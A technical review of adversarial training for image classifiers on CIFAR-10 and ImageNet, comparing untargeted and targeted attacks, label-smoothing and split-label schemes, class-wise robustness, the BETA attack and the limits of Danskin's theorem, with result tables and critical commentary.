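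$$g_y = 1 - \cos\theta_y + \beta \;\;\text{(true class)}, \qquad g_j = \cos\theta_j + \beta \;\;\text{(wrong class)}.$$

The constant $\beta$, set to 0.2, stops the factors from reaching zero. "Self-paced" means that the factors change with the angles during training, so nobody has to list the similar pairs in advance.

Suppose a cat image has cosines of 0.8 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.1 for truck, and $s = 5$. Without the factors, an update pushes the dog score down with a weight of 0.26 and the truck score down with a weight of 0.02. With the factors included and held fixed during the update, the dog weight nearly doubles to 0.51, while the truck weight stays at about 0.02.

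The second term compares the model's probabilities on the unaltered image, $p_j$, with those on the attacked image, $p'_j$:

$$L_{\text{rob}} = \alpha \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{p'_j} + \sum_j \left(p_j \log\frac{p_j}{p'_j}\right)^2.$$

The first sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Its positive and negative terms partly cancel. Squaring each term prevents this and gives large changes more weight, which encourages the model to keep an image's neighbours the same after the attack. Training uses $\alpha = 0.2$ and a 10-step attack that raises $L_{\text{rob}}$.

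The method builds on TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training that adds only the divergence to cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The other baselines are ordinary PGD training, three methods that give difficult images more weight (MART, GAIRAT and MAIL-AT), and SEAT, which averages the model's weights over training. All use ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

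| Training method | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 84.35% | 46.70% | 46.90% |
| TRADES | 82.12% | 51.82% | 47.32% |
| MART | 83.08% | 54.87% | 47.87% |
| GAIRAT | 83.14% | 54.85% | 35.90% |
| MAIL-AT | 83.80% | 55.06% | 44.32% |
| SEAT | 83.20% | 55.86% | 47.43% |
| SPAT | 84.08% | 58.33% | 48.09% |

SPAT beats TRADES by 6.5 points and MART by 3.5 under PGD, but under AutoAttack, a stronger test, its leads shrink to 0.8 and 0.2. Differences of a few tenths mean little here, because ordinary PGD training scores higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack should be harder. On a larger network, SPAT scored 54.92% under AutoAttack and TRADES scored 53.40%, but SPAT was 1.2 points less accurate on unaltered images.

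Separating similar classes also accounts for only part of the gain under PGD. In separate runs, fixing the vector lengths raised the robust accuracy of TRADES from 51.8% to 54.6%. Adding the class factors brought it to 56.1%, and adding the squared term brought it to 59.6%. Changing the length $s$ alone had a larger effect than any of these steps. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased robust accuracy from 49.5% to 61.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.6% to 81.2%.

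The SPAT model classified 30.6% of attacked dog images as cats, compared with over 40% for a network that had received no adversarial training. This comparison can't show that reweighting reduced the confusion, because the two networks also differ in whether they received adversarial training. A fair test would compare SPAT with ordinary adversarial training.

### Hard classes become harder

Ordinary untargeted adversarial training helps some classes much more than others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained the same CIFAR-10 network with and without PGD attacks and measured the error for each class, again with a budget of 8/255. They selected the two classes with the highest error after standard training and the two with the lowest.

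| Class | Error on unaltered images, standard training | Same, adversarial training | Error under PGD, standard training | Same, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 100% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 100% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 40.8% |

After adversarial training, cats had the largest rise in error on unaltered images of any class (23.5 percentage points) and the smallest fall in error under attack (17.3 points). For cars, the rise was 4.3 points and the fall was 65.7. A shortage of cat images can't explain this, because CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class.

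On unaltered images, adversarial training roughly tripled the error for both cats and cars, so the wider gap between them could just come from the model becoming less accurate overall. Xu and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, though they conclude that adversarial training makes hard classes even harder.

Xu and colleagues use a mathematical model of two classes, each a round cloud of points. One cloud is compact and the other is spread out, and the spread-out class is harder to classify. An attacker moves every point toward the other cloud, so adversarial training is equivalent to standard training on two clouds that lie closer together. The compact class is denser where the clouds overlap, so the classifier makes fewer errors in total if it moves the boundary toward the spread-out class. They prove that, for the best linear classifier, this raises the spread-out class's error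 on unaltered points and lowers the compact class's, so the gap between the classes can widen without a general loss of accuracy.

The proof explains only part of the CIFAR-10 result, where accuracy on unaltered images also fell for the easy classes. Its two-class model also can't predict which wrong class an attack will reach, because there is only one. A class's neighbours may matter as well as its spread. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) puts bird, cat, deer, dog and frog in the harder half of CIFAR-10's classes. All five are animals, and each has five other animal classes nearby, whereas a vehicle class has only three other vehicle classes.

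Xu and colleagues reduced the inequality by giving the worst classes more weight and larger training budgets. The worst class's error rate under attack fell from 82.7% to 69.5%, while the average error rate on unaltered images rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. *GF-Score* lists several later training methods with the same aim. Some researchers pursue this aim by choosing the attack's targets.

### Which errors remain

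In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) tested a network trained with TRADES on all 1,000 cat images in the CIFAR-10 test set. They recorded which classes it mistook the cats for, first on the unaltered images and then under a variant of untargeted PGD.

| Prediction for cat images | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 |
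| Dog | 88 | 254 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 |
| The four vehicle classes together | 42 | 97 |

The attack caused many more mistakes on cat images but hardly changed how they were distributed among the other classes. Dog received 30% of the mistakes on unaltered images and 34% on attacked ones, while the vehicle classes together received 14% and 13%. An even spread would have given the vehicle classes 44%. The attack therefore favours neighbouring classes, but two-thirds of the mistakes went to classes other than dog, so the effective target varies from one cat image to the next.

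This network classified 25.4% of attacked cat images as dogs, although its training gave similar classes no special treatment. The SPAT experiment measured the reverse error, dogs classified as cats, and used a different network and attack. Still, the result suggests that ordinary adversarial training could account for much of the drop to 30.6%.

Tian and colleagues also tested whether another wrong class would replace the nearest one. They took 200 cat images that an attack had caused the network to classify as dogs, removed every dog from the training set and retrained the network. The attack then failed on 119 of the 200 because it couldn't reach another wrong class within the budget. In another experiment, they reduced the weight of the robustness term for dog images only. Robust accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.1% on dogs and rose from 26.2% to 33.6% on cats, so when one class in such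 a pair gains robust accuracy, the other loses some.

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, measured how often a targeted attack can turn one chosen class into another, before and after adversarial training. The attack, which had a perturbation budget of 8/255, used a reference network with standard training. It altered a cat image, for instance, until the network's internal representation of it resembled that of a randomly chosen dog image. Li and Li then tested a different network on the altered image.

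| Attack | Success, standard training | Success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Cat to dog | 71.41% | 9.60% |
| Dog to cat | 80.36% | 15.16% |
| Car to plane | 54.08% | 0.34% |
| Plane to car | 76.74% | 0.40% |

Before adversarial training, similarity between classes made little difference, and turning a plane into a car was easier than turning a cat into a dog. Afterwards, attacks between car and plane almost never worked, while those between cat and dog still succeeded about one time in ten. Attacks generated with an adversarially trained reference network were stronger against the adversarially trained model, but the contrast remained, with success rates of 26.0% for dog to cat, 2.6% for car to plane and 2.0% for plane to car. The attacker never used the tested model's gradients, so a direct attack would probably succeed more often. The sample is also small, with only two pairs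 of classes. Still, the results suggest that untargeted adversarial training removes most confusions between dissimilar classes but leaves many between neighbouring ones.

### When the target is the nearest class

A targeted attacker who lowers the loss on a class $t$ moves the representation in the direction

$$-\nabla_h L_t = \sum_{j \ne t} p_j\,(w_t - w_j).$$

Suppose a model gives a cat image probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for everything else. If the target is dog, the targeted gradient has 98% of its weight on $w_{\text{dog}} - w_{\text{cat}}$, and the untargeted gradient has 80% of its weight on the same vector. PGD ignores the overall size of the gradient, so the two attacks start in much the same direction. If the target is truck, with a probability of 0.001, the targeted gradient has about 90% of its weight on $w_{\text{truck}} - w_{\text{cat}}$, but the untargeted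 gradient has only 1% there.

Untargeted training is therefore fairly similar to training against the nearest class. The two differ mainly on images with several neighbouring classes at similar distances, where the untargeted attack pushes the image towards several classes and the targeted attack pushes it towards only one. If training with nearest-class targets performs much better than untargeted training in an experiment, the cause is more likely to be a change in the labels, the loss or the budget than the choice of target. Random and least-likely targets differ more from untargeted training, because they train the model on directions that an untargeted attack seldom takes.

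## Targeting the most confusing class and changing the label

If untargeted attacks already push most images toward a neighbouring class, choosing that class as the target should change little. *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, by Jianyu Wang and Haichao Zhang, allows a direct check because some of its networks differ only in the target used during training. Wang and Zhang also altered the labels, which affected their results much more than the choice of target did.

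For each CIFAR-10 training image, their attacker picks the most confusing class, the wrong class to which the model gives the highest probability:

$$t = \arg\max_{k \ne y} \, p_k(x).$$

The attack starts from a random point within the budget and takes one step down the gradient of the loss on $t$. The aim was speed, and one step takes far less computation than the seven that Mądry and colleagues used. But single-step training risks gradient masking and label leaking, in which the alteration itself reveals the true label.

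Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist within the budget but an attacker can't find them by following the model's gradients. It inflated the single-step scores of the first adversarially trained ImageNet model, whose loss surface was sharply bent. The loss surface can also be so flat that the gradient rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic, which leaves the attacker no direction to follow. An attacker who uses more steps, a different loss or no gradients at all may still fool the model.

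Wang and Zhang expected targeted attacks to reduce both problems because the attacker no longer follows the gradient of the loss on the true label. They preferred the most confusing class to the least likely one because a small change rarely moves an input far toward a very different class. Against one of their networks, a single step toward the least likely class left accuracy at 75.5%. A single step toward the most confusing class left it at 55.4%, about the same as an untargeted step (55.8%).

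They trained six networks with a budget of 8/255 and ordinary labels, and tested them with untargeted attacks:

| Target in training | Random start | Unaltered images | Single-step attack | 7-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| None | Yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 48.0% |
| Least likely class | No | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Least likely class | Yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 36.0% |
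| Most confusing class | No | 86.4% | 70.7% | 40.3% |
| Most confusing class | Yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 48.4% |

Without a random start, training with the most confusing target gave 40.3% robust accuracy, while untargeted training gave 0%. With a random start, the target added only 0.4 points over untargeted training, as the similarity between the two gradients would suggest. The target and the random start therefore seem to protect against the same failure, and a network trained with one gains little from the other. At training budgets of 12 or 16, Wang and Zhang saw label leaking and gradient masking return even with both.

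Targeting the least likely class did not prevent label leaking here, although it did for Kurakin and colleagues on ImageNet. With only ten classes, the least likely class may be the same for most images of a given class, so the target could reveal the true class.

### A label that avoids the target

Wang and Zhang then let the attacker alter the label too. An ordinary "hard" label puts all its weight on the true class. Their method moves a share $\epsilon_y$ of that weight to the wrong classes, roughly in the way that raises the loss most. The loss on class $k$ is $v_k = -\log p_k$, so the largest shares go to the classes that the model finds least likely:

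$$y'_k = \epsilon_y \, \frac{v_k - v_t + \gamma}{\sum_{j \ne y} (v_j - v_t + \gamma)}, \qquad k \ne y.$$

The small constant $\gamma$, such as 0.01, keeps the target's share just above zero. The method uses the largest $\epsilon_y$ that leaves the true class with at least nine times the weight of any other class.

Suppose a model with four classes gives a cat image probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog, 0.015 for deer and 0.005 for truck. The attack pushes the image toward dog. The new label gives cat 84.8%, truck 9.4%, deer 5.7% and dog only 0.03%. So the label gives the target less weight than any other class, rather than recording it as the target. If all the wrong classes are equally likely, the formula reduces to label smoothing, an older technique that gives every wrong class the same small share.

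| Training attack | Label | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, untargeted | Hard | 89.8% | 42.9% |
| One step, untargeted | Smoothed | 89.1% | 49.0% |
| One step, most confusing class | Hard | 89.9% | 43.4% |
| One step, most confusing class | Smoothed | 91.1% | 53.3% |
| One step, most confusing class | Altered by the formula | 90.7% | 55.3% |
| Seven steps, untargeted | Hard | 88.0% | 47.6% |
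| Seven steps, untargeted | Altered by the formula | 86.8% | 53.2% |

With hard labels, targeting the most confusing class adds half a point. Changing the label adds another 12 points, 10 of which come from plain label smoothing. With smooth labels, targeting the most confusing class adds 4.3 points.

### The retest with AutoAttack

Wang and Zhang wanted the model to have small gradients because they suspected that small gradients themselves contributed to robustness. They had noticed that the average squared gradient was 395 for a network with standard training and 3.8 after adversarial training. Aiming for small gradients is risky, because they can also come from gradient masking.

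Their best network, trained for longer and with a budget of only 4, had 92.9% clean accuracy and 66.9% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at a budget of 8. In their tests, attacks generated on other networks worked less well than direct attacks, which they took as evidence against gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020) then introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* and tried it on this network and the one from Mądry and colleagues.

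| Test | Wang and Zhang | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 92.82% | 87.14% |
| Untargeted PGD variant, cross-entropy loss | 69.62% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack, no gradients | 66.77% | 53.10% |
| Targeted PGD variant, different loss | 29.73% | 44.28% |
| Targeted FAB | 29.10% | 44.75% |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 26.93% | 44.04% |

The network that had looked about 20 points more robust than the older one was actually 17 points less robust. The two targeted attacks, which tried each of the nine wrong classes in turn, exposed nearly all of the weakness. Targeting specific classes was only part of the reason, because an untargeted attack with the same loss as the targeted PGD variant had already reduced accuracy to 36.58%. That loss compares differences between scores and doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant, so overconfidence can't flatten it.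 As of April 2026, a sister network ranked 93rd of 99 entries on RobustBench, with 29.35% robust accuracy.

Croce and Hein did not test a version with hard labels, so their result can't show which part of the method failed. Other evidence points to the label. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that smoothing defeats many gradient attacks without making a model reliably robust, and that attacks with larger steps and repeated restarts still succeed. Croce and Hein's measurements fit this: when they raised the PGD step from a quarter of the budget to twice the budget, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 35.2% on Wang and Zhang's network but rose slightly on that of Mądry and colleagues. Steps that large amount to a guided random search, which should help the attack only if the local slope is misleading. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) produced gradient masking on purpose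 with a similar combination of single-step attacks, a large random start and smoothed labels, and the resulting network also did well against PGD.

Wang and Zhang's ImageNet experiment shows the target's effect more clearly. They trained ResNet-152 with altered labels and two-step attacks toward the most confusing class, and compared it with the ResNet-152 that Xie and colleagues had trained with 30-step attacks toward random classes. Under 100-step untargeted PGD with a budget of 16, the two networks had nearly the same accuracy, at 7.4% and 7.3%. Under 100-step attacks with random targets, Wang and Zhang's network scored 26.6% and Xie and colleagues' scored 41.7%. Wang and Zhang suggest that each network may best resist attacks in the directions used to train it, but the different number of attack steps in training could also explain the gap.

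### Giving the target a share of the label

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, did record the target in the label. Their attacker draws a target class at random and takes one step toward it. The altered image then gets the label

$$y' = (1-\epsilon)\,e_y + \epsilon\,e_t,$$

where $e_k$ is the hard label for class $k$ and $\epsilon$ is also the perturbation budget. They call this targeted labeling. Using one number for two unrelated quantities works only because they measure pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. They draw $\epsilon$ at random between 0 and 0.025 for training, so the target never gets more than 2.5% of the label. On the 0–255 scale the same budgets run up to about 6, and the formula would make no sense.

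They trained ResNet-50 on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with attacked and unaltered images in each batch, and compared accuracy on unaltered test images:

| Training | Label of the attacked image | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | (no attacked images) | 73.3% |
| Untargeted single step | Hard | 65.8% |
| Random target, single step | Hard | 68.3% |
| Random target, single step | Smoothed over all classes | 67.1% |
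| Random target, single step | Split between true class and target | 69.4% |

The smoothed version is a control that takes the same share $\epsilon$ from the true class but spreads it over all 100 classes. If soft labels alone explained the result, it should have matched the split label, but it did worse than even the hard label. Giving the weight to the class that the attack had aimed at is apparently what helped.

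Targets are random, so if the model couldn't detect them in the altered images, the split labels would average out to label smoothing over many rounds of training. The model can do better with split labels than with smoothing only if it can detect the target in the altered pixels.

The differences are small, however. On 10,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of almost half a point, and the researchers trained only one network per method. The 2.3-point lead over smoothing is fairly convincing, but the 1.1-point lead over the hard label could be luck. Choosing a target at all made a larger difference (2.5 points over the untargeted attack), perhaps because a random target makes the attack weaker.

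Laugros and colleagues give no robust accuracy for the three alternatives, so the split label may have preserved clean accuracy by giving up some robustness. They did test the split-label network with ten-step PGD at a budget of 0.04, about 10/255. It kept 74% of its clean accuracy when the attack aimed at the least likely class, but only 10% when the attack had no target.

### What the model learns from a split label

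Laugros and colleagues attribute their result to "non-robust features", patterns that predict a class well but that people can hardly see. An attack that targets "truck" adds truck patterns to a photograph of a cat. If the image has the hard label "cat", the model learns to ignore those patterns, even though they help it recognise real trucks. Splitting the label between "cat" and "truck" lets the model learn that the image shows a cat but contains some truck patterns.

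The loss shows how this works. If the target has a share $\lambda$ of the label, then

$$L = -(1-\lambda)\log p_y - \lambda \log p_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = p_t - \lambda.$$

With a hard label, $\lambda = 0$, and every update pushes the target's score down, however low its probability already is. With a split label, the push stops once the target's probability has fallen to $\lambda$, which averages 0.0125 in this experiment. At that value, if the attack has raised the probability of truck to 0.10, the downward push is 0.0875 instead of 0.10, so the two labels have almost the same effect on training.

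But if the attack has barely changed the image and truck is still at 0.001, the update raises the truck score instead, with a push of 0.0115, on what is essentially a plain photograph of a cat. This error is mild, and the unaltered images in the batch help correct it. It would be far more serious with the half-and-half labels that Abreu and colleagues used. The share in targeted labeling depends on the budget, regardless of how far the attack got, which is a weakness when targets are random and often out of reach.

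An experiment in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) gave each altered image the target class as its whole label. The attack altered each CIFAR-10 class towards another, for instance cats towards frogs and frogs towards trucks, and the researchers labelled the results "frog" and "truck". They removed all the altered cat photographs from the training set. The trained network still recognised unaltered cats, though it had trained on no cat photographs, so the attack's patterns carry information about the target class. But it tended to classify unaltered frogs as trucks, because it had connected the label "truck" with the frogs themselves as well as with the patterns added to them.

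*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that hard labels also introduce errors into the training data, because an attack changes which classes an image plausibly belongs to, but the altered image keeps its original label. Several later methods instead take the label from a model's predictions, which can vary from image to image. According to *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025), one method uses the predictions of a model trained on unaltered images, while others treat such predictions as harmful and use those of a larger adversarially trained model.

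### Targets without classes

In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabelled images. It receives two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of a photograph and learns to give them similar internal representations. Contrastive methods also push the representations of different photographs apart, while positive-only methods, such as SimSiam and BYOL, do not. In a positive-only method, an untargeted attacker can only move one copy's representation away from the other's, and the direction doesn't matter.

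Kim, Ha and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning*, gave the attacker a destination, another photograph $x'$ from the same batch. They choose the one with the highest score

$$S(x, x') = -\sum_k q'_k \log q'_k + \frac{e \cdot e'}{\|e\|\,\|e'\|}.$$

The first term is the entropy of $q'$, the probabilities obtained by treating the network's outputs for $x'$ as if they were class scores. It is high when the network is unsure about $x'$. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign, but according to the text, targets should have high entropy.) The second term measures how similar the representations $e$ and $e'$ of the two photographs are. The attack then moves $x$ toward $x'$, and training pulls the altered copy back toward the original, so this method has no equivalent of a split label.

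Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 by freezing each trained ResNet-18 and fitting one final layer with labels. They limited perturbations to 8/255 in training and testing.

| Method | Attack in training | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam (positive-only) | Untargeted | 71.78% | 32.28% | 24.41% |
| SimSiam | Random target | 73.25% | 42.85% | not reported |
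| SimSiam | Chosen target | 74.87% | 44.71% | 36.39% |
| BYOL (positive-only) | Untargeted | 72.65% | 16.20% | 0.01% |
| BYOL | Chosen target | 84.52% | 31.20% | 22.01% |
| RoCL (contrastive) | Untargeted | 78.14% | 42.89% | 27.19% |
| RoCL | Random target | 79.26% | 43.45% | not reported |
| RoCL | Chosen target | 80.06% | 45.37% | 27.95% |
| ACL (contrastive) | Untargeted | 79.96% | 39.37% | 35.97% |
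| ACL | Chosen target | 78.45% | 39.71% | 35.81% |

For SimSiam, the target raised robust accuracy by 12 points under both PGD and AutoAttack. Most of the gain under PGD came from having any target, since a random photograph added 10.6 points and the selection rule only 1.9 more. Most of the rule's benefit came from similarity, which gave 44.59% robust accuracy when used alone. Entropy alone gave 40.35%, less than a random choice.

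Contrastive methods gained much less, and ACL gained nothing under AutoAttack. These methods' untargeted attacks already push an image toward other images, so a target adds little. The BYOL comparison is weaker evidence because Kim and colleagues had to rebuild the untargeted version themselves. They note that the untargeted version's original developers reported 37.88% for a larger network, which is higher than the targeted version's result here.

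Kim and colleagues also offer a proof that targeted attacks make larger changes to the image. But the proof compares distances between representations rather than the sizes of the changes, which the same budget limits for both kinds of attack. A more plausible explanation comes from their plots of the representations, where untargeted attacks left images close to where they started and targeted attacks moved them near the boundaries between classes.

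None of the three papers breaks down the trained models' errors by class. Wang and Zhang report only accuracy, as do Laugros and colleagues, who give some of their results as a ratio to clean accuracy. Kim and colleagues come closest by counting the classes from which their rule drew its targets. For photographs of airplanes, about a third of the targets were ships or birds, the classes that a separate, adversarially trained classifier most often confused with airplanes, compared with about a fifth expected from random choice. The rule can therefore find confusable images without labels, but Kim and colleagues did not count how many airplanes the trained network still mistook for ships or birds.

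## Attacking every wrong class and keeping the strongest attack

Wang and Zhang's attacker chooses its target class in advance, using the model's probabilities on the unaltered image, but the most probable wrong class isn't always the easiest to reach. An attacker with more computing time can try every wrong class and keep the strongest attack. Robey and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. They argue that it fixes a flaw in the usual min-max problem, where the attacker raises the cross-entropy loss.

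### Why a higher loss need not mean an error

When a model answers wrongly, the true class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.693. The loss divided by 0.693 is therefore an upper bound on the error count, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. Lowering the loss in training limits how many answers can be wrong. If the average loss falls to 0.069, for example, at most 10% of them can be. But an attacker who raises the loss isn't guaranteed to cause a mistake, because the error count can stay at zero while its upper bound rises.

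Robey and colleagues illustrate this with two possible outputs for the same image. With 100 classes, and a small constant of theirs set to 0.001, the probabilities are:

| | True class | Second class | Each of the other 98 | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.010 | correct | 4.51 |
| Output B | 0.499 | 0.501 | 0 | wrong | 0.70 |

An attacker who maximises the loss and can reach both outputs picks A and misses the error at B. A loss below 0.693 guarantees a correct answer, and a loss above $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, guarantees a wrong one. Between those values, the answer can be right or wrong. This range is empty for two classes, but it extends to 2.30 for ten classes and to 4.61 for a hundred.

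The table doesn't show that an attack on a real image would ever face this choice. A second example in the paper comes closer, with an image made of two numbers, a linear classifier and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.8. The true class has score $-x_2$, the two wrong classes have scores $-x_1$ and $x_1$, and the image starts at $(0, -1)$. Moving left raises one wrong score and moving right raises the other equally, so the loss is highest at $(0, -0.2)$, where it is 0.97 and the model is still correct. An attack that targets only the class with score $x_1$ reaches $(0.57, -0.43)$, where the loss is only 0.92 but the model is wrong. Restarting the untargeted attack from other points wouldn't help, since the loss has a single peak within the budget.

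### Why the best untargeted attack is a targeted one

Robey and colleagues replace the attacker's loss with the margin of a wrong class $j$:

$$M_j(x) = z_j(x) - z_y(x).$$

Their Proposition 1 concerns the largest margin that any wrong class can reach within the budget. If this margin is positive, the change that produces it is an adversarial example. If it isn't, the image has no adversarial example within the budget. The proof is short:

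1. The model misclassifies an image exactly when some wrong class outscores the true class, which means that at least one margin is positive. (A tie counts as correct here.)
2. Suppose the largest margin is positive, and that class $j^*$ reaches it with the change $\delta^*$. Then $j^*$ outscores the true class at $x + \delta^*$, so the model makes an error there.
3. Suppose instead that the largest margin is zero or negative. No margin at any permitted point is larger, so no wrong class outscores the true class anywhere within the budget.

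The attacker can search over classes and changes in either order:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\max_{j\ne y}\, M_j(x+\delta) \;=\; \max_{j\ne y}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\, M_j(x+\delta).$$

The margins form a table with a row for each wrong class and a column for each permitted change. The largest margin is the same whether we search the table by column or by row. Searching a single row is a targeted attack on that class's margin, so the best untargeted attack is the best of $K-1$ targeted attacks.

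The left side of the equation describes an existing attack, in which a single run of PGD raises whichever margin is currently the largest. The proposition also applies to that attack if it finds the true maximum. Splitting the problem into $K-1$ searches therefore helps only if it makes the maximum easier to find.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) shows how attacking every wrong class can help. Its "MultiTargeted" attack restarts PGD with a new target class each time. In the paper's simplest example, the image is a single number. Raising the number favours one wrong class, but never by enough to cause an error, while lowering it lets the other wrong class win. An attack that maximises the larger of the two wrong classes' margins moves toward whichever class is ahead at its random starting point, so it fails half the time.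 Two such attempts succeed 75% of the time, whereas one attempt for each wrong class always succeeds.

They then drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an adversarial example existed, two attempts on the larger margin found one in 96.2% of cases. This fell to 92.4% when only one wrong class could be reached. Attacking each wrong class separately therefore matters most for robust models, which have few reachable errors.

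Gowal and colleagues prove that their attack always finds the best change for linear models, but they can also construct models on which ordinary PGD does better. In practice, the gains were modest. Their attack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.03%, compared with 45.8% under the original 20-step PGD. On MNIST, a carefully tuned ordinary PGD attack did slightly better, lowering accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.36% under theirs.

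Robey and colleagues describe their proposition as an extension of this theorem from linear models to all models. But the proposition applies only to a perfect search, while the theorem covers what a gradient search will find. A perfect search using the margin would never find fewer errors than a search using cross-entropy. In tests with PGD, however, cross-entropy finds more errors on some models, although the margin is on average the most reliable single objective, according to *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022).

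### The Best Targeted Attack, step by step

Robey and colleagues call their attack the Best Targeted Attack, or BETA. For an image $x$ with true class $y$, it works as follows:

1. For each wrong class $j$, start a separate change $\delta_j$ at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin $M_j(x+\delta_j)$ with respect to $\delta_j$.
3. Move $\delta_j$ in the direction that raises this margin. A standard optimiser such as RMSprop, which adapts the step for each pixel, sets the size of the move.
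4. If the result lies outside the budget or the valid range of pixel values, return to the nearest permitted point.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every class, for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Compare the final margins and return the change with the largest one.

The training loop then draws an image, runs the attack against the current model, computes the cross-entropy loss on the altered image with its correct label, and updates the weights to lower that loss. This two-level problem is the "non-zero-sum game" in the paper's title, because the attacker optimizes the margin while the model is trained on cross-entropy, so one side's gain no longer equals the other's loss.

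In the invented cat example, the attack targeting dog ends with a margin of 0.10 and the attack targeting truck ends with a margin of −0.50. BETA keeps the dog attack, so the model trains on an error that untargeted PGD would have missed.

Each image needs $K-1$ attacks, one for each wrong class. With ten rounds per attack, this takes 90 gradient computations per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 10 for ordinary PGD training. The weight update adds one more to both. The attacks would take 990 computations per image on CIFAR-100 and 9,990 on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues suggest attacking only the few wrong classes with the highest scores, which reduces the computation but no longer tries every wrong class.

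Training also wastes most of this work, since it uses only one of the nine altered images. An appendix describes a smoother version that trains on all of them and weights class $j$ in proportion to $e^{\mu M_j}$. With $\mu = 1$, the dog attack would get 65% of the weight and the truck attack 35%. With $\mu = 10$, the dog attack would get 99.8%. Robey and colleagues report no results for this version.

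BETA tests finished models well for the compute it uses. With 30 rounds and no restarts, it came within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models and ran about five times as fast. But the targeted PGD variant already in AutoAttack matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine models with the same number of rounds.

### Danskin's theorem

Any adversarial training loop that updates the weights as if the attacker's change were fixed takes a shortcut. The attacker responds to the model, so new weights would lead to a different change. In the min-max problem, a result from the 1960s called Danskin's theorem justifies the shortcut. Write $g(\theta, \delta)$ for the loss with weights $\theta$ and change $\delta$, and write the worst loss as

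$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} g(\theta, \delta).$$

Mądry and colleagues state two conditions. The set $S$ of permitted changes must be compact (closed and bounded), as a perturbation budget is. The loss must also be differentiable in the weights for every permitted change, with a gradient that varies continuously with both. If, in addition, only one change $\delta^*$ reaches the maximum, then

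$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*).$$

The loss is nearly flat around its peak, so when a small update to the weights slightly shifts the worst change, that shift barely affects the loss. If the peak lies on the edge of the budget, the worst change can move along the edge, where the loss is also nearly flat. The update therefore affects the loss almost entirely through the direct effect of the weights.

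Neural networks violate all but the first of these requirements:

- **Differentiability.** Common networks contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless because training almost never lands exactly on a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks, but this version still needs a change that truly maximises the loss. With a wrong one, the computed direction can be zero and training can stall.
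- **An exact maximum.** PGD finds only local peaks, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local peak is the true maximum within some smaller region, so the update still makes progress against attacks confined to that region.
- **A single maximum.** In a talk on the work of Robey and colleagues, their co-author Volkan Cevher presented measurements in which PGD, started from different points around one image, ended at clearly different changes with similar losses.

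Mądry and colleagues thought the last requirement unnecessary. In a corollary, they stated that the gradient at any maximiser gives a direction in which the worst loss falls. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false. Cevher's slides give the counterexample $g(\theta,\delta) = \theta\delta$ with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, for which the worst loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ every $\delta$ is a maximiser, and choosing $\delta = 1$ gives a gradient of 1, so according to the corollary, lowering $\theta$ should reduce the worst loss. But $|\theta|$ rises in both directions from zero. Mądry and colleagues had proved only that the worst loss rises along the gradient, and they assumed that it falls in the opposite direction.

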